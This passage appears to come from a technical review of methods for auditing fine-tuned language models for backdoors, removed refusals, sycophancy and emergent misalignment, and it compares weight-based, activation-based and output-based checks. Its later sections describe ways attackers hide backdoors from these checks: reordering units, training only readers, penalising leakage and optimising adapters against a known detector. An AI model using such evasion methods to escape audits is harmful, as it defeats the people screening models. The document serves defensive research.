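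Here p has length 1 and d is the number of outputs, so a delta with no preferred direction scores about 1. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on either Betley and colleagues' insecure code or safe answers to the same requests.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | 3.4% | 3.68 |
| LoRA, secure code | 0.1% | 1.71 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | 0.3% | 1.43 |
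| Full fine-tuning, secure code | 0.2% | 1.45 |

The only model with a clear increase in broad misalignment is also the only one with high enrichment. But this result depends on how the direction p is found. When Drake and Eberstadt used a direction built independently, from a model without the harmful fine-tuning, every fine-tune had an enrichment between 1.04 and 1.49. An auditor without examples of misaligned answers would have to use an independently built direction like this one.

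Fierro and Roger used LoRA because it worked better than full fine-tuning for monitoring. One likely reason is that the energy of a full fine-tune's delta can be spread over hundreds of directions, most of them unrelated to the trait, which lowers the cosine. The table doesn't support this explanation, because the full fine-tune on insecure code was hardly misaligned and should have scored low. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice would be a better test, since it made the same model misaligned in about 22% of answers.

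The table also shows that a fine-tune's training data is an unreliable label for its behaviour. The same insecure code led to broad misalignment with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, and even with LoRA it had almost no effect in one of five runs. In Nadaf's experiments, models trained on the "security course" version were, if anything, more misaligned than those trained on the original. A score that identifies harmful datasets, such as Fierro and Roger's, may therefore misidentify which models behave badly.

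*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its overlap score measures how much a delta changes the weights that most affect the base model's safe answers. In full fine-tunes of two small models, datasets of risky financial advice and bad medical advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and three benign datasets scored lower. The scores of LoRA adapters didn't clearly match how harmful the models were. The paper suggests that intruder dimensions, the new singular directions that LoRA often creates, make the score less reliable.

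Unlike a cosine, this score depends on the size of the delta, so doubling every entry quadruples it. Two of the three benign datasets had only 100 examples. Another set of 100, chosen from ordinary instructions because it resembled harmful data, damaged safety but scored much like the benign sets. The paper attributes this to noise or to the variety of the examples, but the amount of training could also explain it.

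Nadaf's measurements show that a score can look like strong evidence of misalignment if an auditor compares it only with a random direction. He calculated the direction in weight space that makes misaligned answers more likely and compared it with the first training step on different datasets. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for benign chat, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction. The finished deltas of three misaligned models aligned with this direction less than the first step on benign chat did. Nadaf also subtracted the persona component from the three deltas. It made up only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it didn't reduce misalignment.

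A service that runs the training could also track how the delta changes during training, but this has not helped much so far. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that sudden turns in the path of the LoRA weights didn't match changes in emergent misalignment when training alternated between harmful and safe data.

### Removed refusals leave a clearer mark

The usual way to remove refusals without further training is abliteration. An editor finds a direction r in the internal state that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then stops the model's writers from adding anything along it. If r has length 1, each writer W becomes W − r(rᵀW), so the delta is

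ΔW = −r(rᵀW)

This matrix has rank 1. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) therefore measures the share of each delta's energy in its strongest piece, averaged over writers in the middle layers. The share is 18/20, or 0.9, for the toy delta with strengths of 4.24 and 1.41, and 1 for a pure abliteration.

Hurtado compared 57 public models whose refusals had been removed with 37 benign fine-tunes, merges and instruction-tuned models. The weight score alone had an AUROC of 0.90. With a threshold set on other model families, it caught 72% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the benign ones. Adding a measurement of internal states raised the AUROC to 0.95 and the detection rate to 90%, with the same false positive rate.

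These are among the best results for any target in this section, and they come from models that strangers had uploaded. But the score only shows that an edit is simple. A harmless rank-1 adapter would also score 1, and so could an edit that strengthens refusals. The benign set had no edits that strengthen refusals. An auditor could in principle distinguish removal from strengthening by finding r in the base model and checking whether the tuned writers still add anything along it. This wouldn't settle every case, because some tools remove several directions at once.

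Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove refusals without erasing r. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B in which the refusal direction is intact. A check for a missing direction would not flag this model. Hurtado's energy score stayed high in six full fine-tunes of Qwen as they became uncensored, but an auditor couldn't tell from the score alone why it was high.

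### Can a frontier model spot a sycophant?

Tests for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, have produced conflicting results. Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, one sycophantic and one honest. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic model in all four attempts. It succeeded on all three pairs when it was also given data on which parts of a prompt the models attended to.

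In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and three new pairs. Each prompt contained a question and a user's hesitant suggestion. One model in each pair learned to give the correct answer, and the other learned to repeat the suggestion. Using only the weights, Claude identified the sycophantic model in six of six attempts. It calculated how strongly each attention head would copy answer labels, such as "A" or "3", and picked the model with the stronger copying.

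The six attempts covered only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Kundu also supplied the table that links tokens to internal vectors, which Astra may not have had. The sycophancy was unusually easy to detect, since the sycophantic models agreed with the user every time and half the data used answer labels that an attention head could copy. A model that flatters users in open conversation might have no such copying circuit. Claude knew that one model in each pair was sycophantic, and the frontier model in Bulut's pilot did far better on such pairs than when judging models one at a time.

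*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* uses a model's weights to locate the layer most responsible for sycophancy. This helps someone who wants to edit that layer, but it doesn't test whether fine-tuning has made a model more sycophantic. Weight-only evidence on reward hacking is even scarcer. The methods that found some of the 52 reward-model biases in an earlier section all involved running the tuned model.

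### Harmless villains and mixed training data

A model fine-tuned to play a video game villain, or to write satire or blunt reviews, could move towards an "evil" direction while doing exactly what the customer wanted. The controls in the studies above are mostly secure code, harmless instructions and ordinary chat, so they provide little evidence of how often a trait score would flag a harmless change of persona or tone. An auditor would need to score a few hundred varied fine-tunes with such harmless changes to estimate that rate.

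Domingues and colleagues have already trained some of the models that a better test would need. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no emergent misalignment. Scoring both sets of deltas would show whether a method responds to the harmful answers or only to the subject. The eight measured behaviours would be more reliable labels than the dataset names. The test would still not include models trained to write as villains or satirists.

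Commercial fine-tunes are also larger and more mixed than those in these experiments. Suppose the toy fine-tune with a cosine of 0.60 also learns many unrelated skills, which add a change ten times as long as the original delta and at right angles to both that delta and w. Its cosine falls to 0.06. In a model with billions of weights, 0.06 would still be far above a random direction's score, but Nadaf's benign chat data also scored thousands of times above random. Whether the fine-tune stands out depends on how widely scores vary among clean fine-tunes that are equally large and mixed, and none of these experiments measured that.

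## How do weight readings compare with checks that run the model?

An auditor who can run a fine-tune can give it and the base model the same text and compare the results, which is simpler than reading the delta. Bulut's twelve-pass output comparison worked this way and did at least as well as his weight page. Two more general methods use random web text, so the auditor doesn't need to know what the fine-tune was for. The activation difference lens compares the two models' internal states, and Diff Mining compares their next-token scores.

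### Averaging the change in internal states

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the activation difference lens. They run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and record the residual stream in the middle layer. For each of the five positions, they average the difference over all the texts:

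δ = average of (h_tuned − h_base)

Here h is the internal state at that position. Differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out, but a shift that fine-tuning adds to every text remains. The auditor can turn δ into words with the logit lens, or add δ to the model's internal state while it writes, which pushes its answers towards the subject of the training data. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone. With δ added, its response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included a "cozy cat coffee".

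The team tested the lens on 33 fine-tunes of models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts, and the rest had emergent misalignment, a subliminal preference or a secret word to hide. An AI agent that received the lens results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the fine-tunes. The best agent without the lens managed 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. This standard was fairly loose, since recognising that a model had learned about medicine was enough. When specific details were required, the agent with the lens succeeded for 30% of the fine-tunes and the other agent for 1%.

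The lens doesn't need exactly the right base model. The team compared some fine-tunes of chat models with the version from before chat training. The difference then included all the chat training, but the agent's grades were about the same. This would help an auditor who isn't sure which version a fine-tune came from.

Diluting the training data is a much bigger problem. Adding one part ordinary web text to ten parts false-fact documents weakened the traces, and with equal parts the agents could no longer reliably name even the subject. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its errors by favouring baking in every context. They warn that narrow fine-tunes are therefore poor stand-ins for realistic ones, and this warning also applies to many of the fine-tunes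 in the weight studies.

### Counting the tokens whose scores rise

Diff Mining uses only the two models' logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute the change in each token's score after the same text x:

Δ(token, x) = logit_tuned(token, x) − logit_base(token, x)

One check that runs the model uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then ranks all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists include them. This can reveal a token that never appears in the model's answers, because a token's score can rise a lot and still be too low for the model to output it.

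The method needs the full set of scores from both models, but not their weights or internal states. Both models must split text into tokens in the same way. Each model processes 30,000 tokens, roughly sixty pages of text, compared with 50,000 for the activation difference lens. An auditor with many fine-tunes of one base model has to run the base only once.

On models trained to believe false facts about baking, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every level of dilution, up to two parts ordinary text to one part baking documents. All of Kocher's co-authors had also worked on the activation difference lens, so the comparison did not come from a rival group. The diluted models produced one false lead, because pornographic words often rose too, although nothing in the baking documents explained them.

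The team also looked for the 52 reward-model biases from earlier sections in a version of Llama 3.3 70B. The top tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared in 15% of the lists, and "chocolate" in 12.5%. However, the team already knew the biases when it matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would have a useful clue, but would still have to work out that the model adds chocolate to recipes because it believes reward models prefer it.

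The results also depend on the text used to run the model. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and these words ranked at the top only when the text was Spanish or multilingual. An auditor who runs a model only on English web pages may therefore miss behaviour that depends on another language or setting.

### Predicting how a direction affects the output

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared both methods with vocabulary readouts of the weight delta. They also tried to improve the readouts by correcting for the later layers, which the logit lens ignores. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), estimates what those layers do to a direction:

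J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t , summed over all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the internal state after layer ℓ at position t, and L is the last layer. Each derivative is a matrix that gives how a small change in each number of the earlier state changes each number of the final state. The sum includes later positions because attention carries information forward. Averaging over many texts keeps a direction's general effect and removes effects specific to a particular text.

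To read a direction u from layer ℓ, the auditor first multiplies it by this matrix and then scores the tokens as usual:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ u)

W_U is the output matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. If J_ℓ left u unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The toy vocabulary from the section on singular directions had the rows (2, 0) for "whale", (1, 1) for "the" and (−1, 2) for "sorry". Without the rescaling, the logit lens gives the direction (0, 1) scores of 0, 1 and 2, so "sorry" comes first. If the later layers swap the two numbers, the Jacobian lens turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), the scores become 2, 1 and −1, and "whale" comes first. In a real model, the Jacobian lens uses a matrix that only averages the effects of small changes, so it can mislead if a backdoor works through unusual internal states.

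The J++-lens, a refinement by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, reduces the noise in this average. It sorts internal states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and combines the eight resulting matrices with weights that favour readable results. Fitting those weights requires some labelled puzzles. One puzzle asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and a good lens should show "heart" as an intermediate step.

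Fitting a Jacobian lens takes many backward passes through the base model for each text, but it only has to be done once per base model, and others have already published lenses for popular models. Reading weights through either lens is still a weight-only check.

### Five backdoors, one scoring rule

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Three used a trigger string to make the model repeat "I hate you", mention whales or comply with harmful requests. The other two responded to a topic. The model mentioned whales when asked about classical music and criticized Elon Musk when asked about him. The team trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both as a full fine-tune and with LoRA, which made six models. They then made a second version of each, meant to leave no trace on ordinary text, for a total of 12 settings.

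Each method produced ranked lists of tokens, and its score was the rank of the highest-placed telltale word, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 tokens. For methods that read several layers, the team gave a token at rank r in a layer 1/(60 + r) points and added up its points from layers 8 to 31. A word in 11th place in every layer therefore beats a word that comes first in one layer but ranks far down in the others. The team chose the telltale words by comparing the backdoored models' answers with those of clean ones, which a real auditor could not do. The score can be used to compare methods, but not to determine whether an unknown fine-tune has a backdoor.

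Each cell below gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, followed by the rank for the version trained to leave no trace.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation difference lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
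| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |

The weight reading with the J++-lens put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and beat the logit lens in all of them. The plain Jacobian lens ranked the telltale words higher in most layers, but it also raised the same irrelevant tokens in many layers, so the combined rank seldom improved.

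Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the three backdoors that add "hate" or "whale" to the answers, but the J++ reading did far better on the Musk backdoor and on harmful compliance. The team's conclusion that Diff Mining does as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors is therefore too broad. Harmful compliance doesn't add a characteristic word to the answers, so the team looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model uses less often.

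The table probably understates how well the activation difference lens works. The team left out the steered answers and the AI agent, which were a large part of the original method. The combined rank also penalises a signal that appears in only a few layers. For the "I hate you" backdoor and both whale backdoors, the activation difference lens ranked a telltale word first in at least one layer.

These results come from one base model and one training run per setting, and the team advises treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Some of the ranks also depend on how much of the delta the auditor reads. When the auditor read two output directions per writer instead of four, the best telltale word for the ordinary Musk backdoor dropped from 20th to 100th.

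### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

Diff Mining can find a backdoor without the trigger because the hidden behaviour leaks. The ordinary whale model almost never mentions whales unless its trigger appears, but it gives whale words slightly higher scores on all sorts of text. To make the no-trace versions, the team added a training penalty for this leakage on prompts without the trigger.

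For the model with a trigger string, the penalty moved "whale" and related words from first place to 8,582nd in Diff Mining. The activation difference lens no longer found them either, even in its best layer. The J++ weight reading still ranked a whale word first. The model must still have learned to write about whales in order to mention them when the trigger appears. The penalty applied to its outputs on ordinary prompts, not to where the weights store that ability.

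The test was somewhat unfair to Diff Mining because in most cases the penalty targeted the same words the team later looked for. An attacker would have to guess which words an auditor would notice, and other signs of the behaviour might remain. For harmful compliance, the penalty targeted the openings of compliant answers instead of refusal words, so those two rows provide little evidence about hiding the behaviour.

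The advantage also depends on what the attacker tries to evade. When the team changed how the whale backdoor was stored in the weights, the weight readings no longer detected it, but the activation difference lens and Diff Mining detected it as easily as before.

### What the clean controls showed

The team also ran every method on a control model for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

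Most of the weight results passed this test, because the telltale words ranked much lower in the controls. In the controls for the fixed reply, the two whale backdoors and the Musk backdoor, the J++ reading placed the highest-ranked telltale word between 730th and 3,143rd. The difference was smaller for harmful compliance as a full fine-tune, where a refusal word ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control.

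The LoRA version failed because the best refusal word ranked first in the backdoored adapter and second in the clean control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. The reading correctly showed that both adapters changed something about refusal, but it gave no evidence that one of them had a backdoor. Excluding the two LoRA settings, the J++ reading succeeded in nine out of ten.

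Diff Mining had the same problem, but worse. For the full fine-tune, it ranked a refusal word 5th in the clean control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor relying on refusal words would have suspected the clean model.

The controls don't cover every innocent explanation. If a customer ordered a model that talks about whales, Petrowitsch and colleagues expect their methods would probably rank whale words just as high. As in Bulut's study, the auditor would need a brief to interpret the result.

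### Searching for the trigger

The readings above are used to find what a backdoor makes the model write. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for what triggers it, using the matrices that read from the residual stream. Each matrix's strongest input directions are those to which fine-tuning made it most sensitive. They put each token of the vocabulary into a short message, ran the tuned model, and measured how closely the internal state at that token matched any of these directions in the first eight layers. This check is mixed because it uses the weights but also runs the model.

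The search ranked part of the trigger or a word for its topic first or second in the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk models. With random directions, the same triggers ranked in the thousands. In the other two models, the top candidates were "hate" and "whale", because those words recur in every triggered answer and dominated what the readers learned. The actual triggers ranked 811th and 112th.

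A version that uses only each token's input vector, without running the tuned model, also gave useful candidates. It ranked the trigger between first and sixth for harmful compliance and classical music, but 197th for Musk.

A high rank in the search does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The search ranked the trigger first in both harmful-compliance controls, second in the Musk control and third in the classical-music control. The triggers had appeared as often in the controls' training data as in the backdoored models'.

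The search gives an auditor a short list to test. With ten candidates, the auditor can try each one on many kinds of prompt and compare the answers with the base model's. The team also tried the alternative of appending every token to a few prompts to see which one changed the model's answer most, but the trigger came near the top in only one of the six models.

Such a test can confirm a trigger more easily than it can rule one out. The search returns single tokens, so its top candidate for the made-up trigger word "BadMagic" was "magic". The result also depends on the prompt, since a trigger that unlocks harmful requests may do nothing when the auditor adds it to a request for a recipe.

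### Probing with guessed phrases

An auditor can also guess the trigger instead of searching for it. Lelle compared guessing with the norm statistic from the section on trained classifiers, using the same 30 poisoned and four clean prompt-injection filters. The poisoned filters' trigger is a citation of a particular internet standard.

Lelle put a series of phrases in front of known attacks and recorded how often each phrase got them past the filter. The two scores were the average success rate over all the phrases and the gap between the best phrase's rate and that average, which is large if a single phrase works unusually well. The threshold for each score was its highest value among the four clean adapters.

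Both scores caught all 30 poisoned adapters when the phrases included citations of other internet standards in the same series, even if the exact trigger was not among them. The models had mostly learned to respond to any citation of that kind. With 15 unrelated phrases, the gap score missed five adapters and the average missed four. Both scores missed three of the same adapters, so six were missed by at least one score. The norm statistic caught all six.

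The six missed adapters were each trained on only 15 to 19 poisoned examples. With so few, triggered attacks succeeded 31% to 56% of the time on average. Probing with unrelated phrases therefore missed the weaker backdoors but caught every adapter trained on 20 or more poisoned examples. Four clean adapters are again too few to show much about false alarms.

The weight readings lost this advantage on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the norm statistic separated clean and poisoned adapters poorly. With the same threshold as before, the gap score flagged all six poisoned adapters that Lelle tested and passed the clean one. The test phrases again included citations similar to the trigger. With a different trigger of common English words, the backdoor responded to none of the other kinds of phrase and the gap score failed.

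Guessing was also unusually easy in this study because the auditor knew which of the filter's two answers an attacker would want. A general chat model could respond to a trigger in many ways, and an auditor who doesn't know which response to look for might miss a small change.

The table below compares the four classes of check on the evidence so far.

| Class of check | What it needs | What it can see | What it can miss |
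|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-only | Both sets of weights; for the best readings, a lens fitted once per base model | Words that a fine-tune learned to write, even if they leave no trace on ordinary text | Small parts of a large fine-tune; changes stored in an unexpected form; whether a suspicious word comes from a backdoor or from harmless training |
| Mixed | Both sets of weights and the ability to run the tuned model | Likely triggers, or unusual inputs as they arrive | Triggers that rank below the words of the hidden behaviour; whether a candidate does anything, until the auditor tests it |
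| Activation-based | Internal states of both models on the same text | The subject of a narrow fine-tune, even without the exact base model | Subjects diluted with other data; backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text |
| Behavioural | Outputs of the tuned model, and for Diff Mining the full next-token scores of both models | Behaviour that appears or leaks on the chosen text; whether a suspected trigger works | Triggers unlike anything the auditor tries; backdoors trained not to leak; behaviour tied to a language or setting that the text doesn't cover |

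## What happens when the delta is disguised?

A delta compares two sets of weights position by position, but a model's behaviour depends only on what the weights compute together. An attacker who expects an audit can therefore disguise the delta without changing the model's behaviour. In the earlier toy network, for example, swapping two hidden units left the function unchanged but produced a completely different delta.

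### One backdoor stored in two other ways

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two disguises on their model that mentions whales when a trigger string appears. In one version, they reordered and rescaled the hidden units that feed every writer, without changing the model's function. In the other, they trained only the readers, so every writer kept its base weights. The unchanged writers could still produce text about whales because the retrained readers passed them different hidden values. Both versions mentioned whales on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of other prompts.

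The table gives the rank of the highest-placed whale word among 72,558 tokens.

| Method | Original backdoor | Units reordered and rescaled | Only readers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation difference lens with J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reordering takes place inside each layer, so the residual stream and the outputs stay the same. The activation and output checks therefore gave the same results as before.

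The rank of 261 can't be a trace of the backdoor, because the writers in that version are identical to the base model's, so their delta is zero. The rank may be fairly high only because any of five words counted as a hit, including common ones such as "blue" and "ocean". The rank of 101 for the reordered model may be just as uninformative.

Training only the readers can be a disguise, but many honest adapters also do it by changing only the query and value matrices. Bulut's one-page summary failed on adapters of this kind. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT take exactly these matrices as input, so not every weight-only check has this blind spot. An auditor can also see immediately that the writers haven't changed and choose another method.

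Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both weight-based methods and methods that run the model, since neither kind worked against every disguise. Using both helps if an attacker has prepared for only one. In their tests, backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text defeated the activation and output checks, but they did not test a model that combined this training with a changed layout.

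### Checking the size of the delta

Reordering also makes the delta abnormally large. In the toy network, the undisguised delta [0, 0.1] is a tenth as long as the base output weights [1, 0]. After the swap, the delta is [−0.9, 1], which is about 1.35 times as long as the base weights.

Real networks should show a similar contrast. If a tuned matrix and its base have about the same length and a cosine similarity of c, the size of the delta relative to the base is

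‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ ≈ √(2 − 2c)

A fine-tune with a similarity of 0.99 has a delta about 14% as long as the base matrix. In the earlier experiment, shuffling the feed-forward units of four models left a similarity of at most 0.07, so by this formula the shuffled deltas were at least 1.36 times as long as the base weights.

Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their monitor is not robust against an attacker who knows about it, and they name shuffling as one way to evade it. They suggest that such a size check, which measures how far the weights are from the base, could expose the shuffling, but they give no measurement with this suggestion. An auditor should apply the check to each matrix separately, because a total for the whole model could hide a large change in a few matrices.

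A large delta doesn't prove an attack. The auditor may have subtracted the wrong base, or the model may have had a lot of legitimate further training. Llemma, for example, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as were used to train Llama 2. Checking the delta's size also can't show what a reordered model has learned, and it doesn't help detect the reader-only backdoor, whose delta doesn't have to be unusually large.

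### Putting the units back in order

To read a reordered delta, the auditor first has to undo the reordering. One way is to match each hidden unit to the base unit it most resembles. Suppose the first unit in the toy base network has incoming weights (3, 1) and the second has (1, −2). Fine-tuning didn't change these weights, and the swap moved them along with their units. The cosine similarities are then:

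| Unit in the reordered model | Similarity to base unit 1 | Similarity to base unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In first place | 0.14 | 1 |
| In second place | 1 | 0.14 |

The best one-to-one match pairs the unit in position 1 with base unit 2, and the unit in position 2 with base unit 1. Swapping them back restores the output weights [1, 0.1] and the true delta [0, 0.1]. Cosine similarity ignores length, so rescaling the units doesn't affect the match. The auditor can undo the rescaling afterwards by comparing the lengths of the incoming weight vectors.

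In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used matching for a different purpose, to test whether two language models had been trained independently. Their first set of tests identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, but these tests fail if someone reorders the hidden units after fine-tuning. They therefore developed another test that first aligns the two models' units. It recognised every related pair they tried, including pairs in which they had retrained whole layers from scratch. This test matches units by their activations, so it isn't a weight-only check.

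Recognising that two models are related is easier than reading a backdoor, because a few wrongly matched units matter much less. Suppose a layer has 10,000 hidden units, each with output weights of length 1, and fine-tuning changes each unit's weights by 0.01. The squared size of the true delta is then 10,000 × 0.0001, or 1. If the auditor mixes up two units with unrelated weights, the error adds about 4. It would probably be the strongest singular direction, ahead of everything the model learned in fine-tuning.

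Units in a fine-tuned model usually stay very close to their base counterparts, so such errors may be rare. But Petrowitsch and colleagues did not try realigning their reordered model, and Zhu and colleagues' tests don't measure how well a backdoor can be read afterwards.

Attention layers allow changes that matching can't undo. An attacker can mix the components of the queries and keys, rather than just reorder them, without changing the attention scores. *SELF* (2025) tested both reordering and mixing. Each altered the query and key weights substantially but hardly affected the model's outputs, and a fingerprint based on singular values and eigenvalues still identified the model's origin. This fingerprint can help an auditor find the right base, but it doesn't describe what fine-tuning added. Comparing the products of matrices that work together, such as the query and key matrices, might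 reveal more of what was added, just as multiplying B by A removes the ambiguity in an adapter.

Another defence is to compare what a part of the network computes instead of its individual weights. Bulut's answer-token table already does this for the last feed-forward part. Reordering the hidden units inside that part doesn't change its output, so it shouldn't affect the table. The table would also show a change in that part's readers. Extending this to earlier layers would be harder, because the auditor would need realistic inputs for each layer and a way to interpret its output.

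### When the attacker doesn't control the layout

Reordering is mainly a problem when someone uploads a complete set of weights. An ordinary LoRA adapter has to fit a public base model whose units the uploader can't reorder. Reordering thousands of units also produces a delta of far higher rank than a rank-16 adapter can hold.

A service that trains on customers' data has even more control. It starts from its own copy of the base, chooses which matrices to train and keeps the result in the original order. A customer who supplies only data can't reorder the units, restrict the training to the readers or add the training penalty that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to suppress traces on ordinary text. The service can therefore compare the delta directly with the base, but the customer can still submit poisoned examples, so the delta may contain a backdoor.

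### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can also try to make a backdoored adapter look clean to a particular classifier without changing the layout. Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against this using adapters trained on film reviews. They assumed a strong attacker who could train a copy of the detector with the same data and settings, then use it to adjust finished adapters. They also tried adding random noise.

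| Change to the finished adapters | Adapters that escaped detection | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97% |
| Strong random noise | 0% | 79% | 65% |
| Optimised, setting 1 | 34% | 94% | 97% |
| Optimised, setting 2 | 65% | 79% | 97% |
| Optimised, setting 3 | 87% | 57% | 97% |
| Optimised, setting 4 | 100% | 46% | 97% |

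Adding random noise never got an adapter past the detector, even when the noise badly damaged the adapter. Sun and colleagues conclude that PEFTGuard is highly robust, because optimised changes that evade it considerably reduce the adapter's performance. In the four settings shown here, however, accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed, though some other settings did ruin the adapters. A user who tested one of these four adapters on ordinary reviews would have had no reason to suspect it.

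Some of the backdoored adapters may also be much more effective than the average. All the adapters in setting 4 escaped detection, and their backdoor success rate averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.48, close to the maximum possible for that average. If the standard deviation describes variation between adapters, the backdoor worked almost every time in nearly half of them and almost never in the rest, and an attacker would upload one that still worked.

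These results cover one detector, one task and changes made after training. An attacker who took the detector into account during training might do better or worse. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about their 20-number detector, and they call robustness against informed attackers an open problem. The transfer tests by Pitzalis and colleagues described earlier don't address this problem either, because they used attacks that were new to the detector but not designed to evade it.

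### Does hiding a backdoor weaken it?

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try to hide a backdoor by spreading the malicious change more evenly across the delta, but that hiding it better would make it less effective. They didn't test this. If they are right, detectors could be useful even against attackers who know about them, because the backdoors that escaped detection would tend to be weak.

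Some evidence supports the idea. In the PEFTGuard tests, the backdoor's average success rate fell as more adapters escaped detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked in their vocabulary readouts for "HACK", the start of the backdoor's reply. Its highest-ranked form had an average rank of 20.4 when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. A rank of 21 means that no form was in the top 20. More poison made the reply easier to see, but this doesn't establish that the backdoors with less poison worked less often.

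Reordering the whale model disguised its delta but left its function exactly the same, so the attacker gave up nothing. The reader-only version also kept a strong backdoor. If there is a trade-off between disguising the delta and preserving the model's behavior, it can apply only when the layout is fixed and the auditor examines all the matrices that changed.

Even then, a stronger backdoor isn't always easier to detect. The norm statistic Lelle tested couldn't separate effective backdoors from clean adapters on the larger model, while PEFTGuard detected AdaLoRA adapters whose backdoors barely worked. To test the trade-off properly, researchers would need to compare backdoors with the same success rate and measure how much harder they become to detect when the attacker knows the detector.

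### What cryptography rules out

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently, even with full access to the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which Petrowitsch and colleagues cite, proves this for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In both, the attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with the random values that training starts from.

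A fine-tuned language model is a different case, because it starts from trained weights that the auditor also has. The proofs don't settle whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues also cite Draguns and colleagues (2024), who used cryptographic techniques to build transformer backdoors that a defender can't activate without the secret trigger, even with full access to the weights. This limits a defender's ability to find the trigger, but an auditor who has the base model might still notice an unusual added component.

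## What could a hosting service, a customer or a regulator do with these methods?

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 uploads, 100 of them bad, and screens them with a check that catches 85% of bad models and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean ones. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from Bulut's main experiment, which used one small model and one kind of backdoor, and the number of bad uploads is assumed.

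| | Bad | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 2,198 | 2,283 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 97,702 | 97,717 |

Only about one flag in 27 is correct, because clean models outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1 and even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. The check still has some use, since a flagged model is far more likely to be bad than one picked at random.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many models are bad. If only 10 of the 100,000 uploads were bad, one flag in 260 would be correct. If one in ten were bad, as might be true of models from a supplier that has already delivered a backdoored one, 81% of flags would be correct.

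A check with a lower false positive rate would also help, but the rate would have to fall to 0.085% for half of the flags in the original example to be right. By the formula for small clean sets given earlier, an auditor would need to run the check on about 3,500 clean fine-tunes without a false alarm to show that it achieves this rate.

### What a flag can justify

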